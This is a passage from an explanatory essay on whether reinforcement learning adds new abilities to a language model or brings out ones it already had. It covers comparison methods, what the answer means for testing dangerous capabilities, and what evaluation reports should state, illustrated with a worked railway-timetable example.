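In the railway case, the base model's scores on the first three tests all depend on the same opening and answer format. Removing a feature gives more independent evidence, because testers compare the trained model with and without that feature. Testers can also remove a shared cause before they run the second test, for instance by showing the base model a few correctly formatted answers.

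### When the results conflict

Sometimes the base model can solve the practised tasks with enough attempts, but the trained model is much better at new combinations of skills. These results are compatible because they concern different problems. The tester should give the base model as many attempts at the combinations as it had at the practised tasks. If it solves them, training made the model more reliable at combining skills. If it doesn't, training made the combinations newly reachable, even though the base model could already solve the practised tasks.

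Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, made this comparison with questions about invented people. For example, the model might have to give the job of an editor's business partner, using the editor's name from the prompt and remembering the rest from training. They fine-tuned one model directly on such questions and another on the two skills separately, remembering facts and reading them from a prompt. They then trained both with RLVR on the combined questions. With 32 attempts per question, the first model before RLVR nearly matched its RLVR-trained version, but the second was still well behind its own at 512, on both familiar and unfamiliar chains of facts.

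Cheng and colleagues conclude that RLVR can create a new skill if the model already has the parts. Their results support this at 512 attempts, though the second model might still catch up if given many more. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives evidence that having the parts matters. When reward training left out a third of the basic skills, its models remained less accurate on problems that needed those skills.

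The tests can also conflict when the trained model has a new feature but removing it doesn't lower the score. The model may have a backup. If two features both detect spare minutes, removing either one may leave the score unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 20 points. The tester should therefore try removing similar features together, and use problems that require the distinction they detect. The tester should also check that the same removal method lowers the score when applied to a feature known to matter. If removing the feature and its possible backups still doesn't lower the score, the feature may be new, but the tester has no reason to think it caused the gain.

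The weights may also barely move even though the trained model solves problems that the base model could not. This is surprising because Nguyen and colleagues expect lazy training to leave hard and rare problems underexplored. The tester should first check whether the baseline understated the base model's ability by giving that model new attempts with better prompts. If the base model still fails, the results are newly reachable despite the small update. The trained model probably solves the problems by using old features in a new way, and matched pairs of cases, like the railway timetables, can show whether it has also learned a new distinction.

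### Consequences for testing dangerous capabilities

When a model passes its safety tests but becomes dangerous after further training, the right response depends on whether the training elicited an existing ability or added a new one. If the ability already existed, the earlier model had it within some budget, and anyone with a copy of that model may be able to bring it out. The developer should retest that model and every other model it cleared by the same methods. If the ability was new, no test of what the earlier model could do would have found it, so the developer needs to test again after further training and control who can train the model.

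A low score does not distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. Some of Cheng and colleagues' models started with similar scores on the combined questions, but RLVR nearly doubled the score of the one that had learned the separate skills and hardly improved the others. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information a model has to absorb from training examples. Before the model learns from each example, the tester records how many bits the correct answer costs. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one in eight costs three bits. The excess description length is then

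> total cost of the n training answers − n × the final model's average cost for a new answer.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and both end with an average loss of 1 bit per example. The first model's loss is 10 bits on the first example, 4 on the second, and 1 on each of the rest, for a total of 112. It absorbed 12 bits, which may have been only enough to indicate which existing ability to use. The second model also starts at 10 bits but improves slowly, and its losses total 600 bits. It absorbed 500, so it probably learned something from the examples.

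Donoway and colleagues warn that learning an answer format also causes a quick early improvement, so testers should score only the answer itself. The measure cannot distinguish a new concept from a large number of new facts. It is still relevant to risk, because people with few resources may be able to elicit a hidden ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that a model learned the codes for medical terms fastest when it already had some hidden knowledge of them.

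For safety testing, the budget should match that of the people who might misuse the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice, asks developers to match those people's ability to elicit dangerous behaviour, including by fine-tuning. If someone misusing the model could teach it a dangerous skill in an afternoon, that skill is within the budget even though it would be new to the model.

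A model's score also depends on how much computing power it is given. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that about 8 per cent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. The institute also estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million raised this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. If a model's score is still rising when the test reaches its limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

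A hidden ability in one model can undermine the safety case for others. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the common practice of clearing a new model because it scores no higher than one already judged safe. If someone later elicits a dangerous ability from the older model, that comparison no longer supports clearing the newer one. The European code then gives developers six months to find another reference model or carry out the assessments they had skipped.

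Elicitation needs its own safeguards against false results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, recommends trying prompts and settings on one set of problems and reporting results on another. It suggests starting by exploring with two to five problems, then using 70 to 80 per cent of the problems for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks researchers to report both failed and successful methods. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have.

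Even careful testers can't prove that an ability is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes elicited hidden abilities long after a model's release. Outside testers are further limited if they can only send prompts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Such access is enough for a baseline test if the developer also provides the base model, but comparing features requires access to both models' internal activity.

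### What a report should state

Developers' reports often omit details that readers need to judge a claim of this kind. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that all three were weak on listing the elicitation conditions in detail. A report on whether a gain is new should state five things:

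1. **The system.** This includes the exact version of the model and any tools or software around it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, because the software around a model affects its results. The version matters because abilities can fade during training. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that a weak final score does not show that a model never learned something.
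2. **The budget.** The report should give the limits on attempts, length, computing power and hints, list the elicitation methods the testers tried, and say whether scores were still rising at the limit.
3. **The inputs.** Readers need to know how the test problems differ from the training problems, and which problems the testers used to choose their prompts.
4. **The claim.** The report should say which of the five claims it makes: speed, reliability, new results, a new distinction or a new ability to learn.
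5. **What would overturn the claim.** Testers should write this down before they see the results. NAAIMES considers such *preregistration* best practice.

For the railway model, the report might read:

> We compared the model before and after RLVR, without tools. Each version had up to 1,280 attempts per problem, 16,000 tokens per attempt and no hints, and the base model used the best of 20 openings, chosen on separate problems. Training used delays of up to 20 minutes. We also tested delays of one to two hours and combinations of complications absent from training. The trained model is more reliable, and it solves 26 of 200 problems that the base model did not solve within this budget. We will withdraw the claim about the 26 problems if the base model solves more than five of them in another 1,280 attempts each. We also think, with less confidence, that the model has learned to distinguish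 delays that a timetable absorbs from delays that it passes on. We will withdraw that claim if the base model can distinguish between timetables that differ only in their spare minutes.
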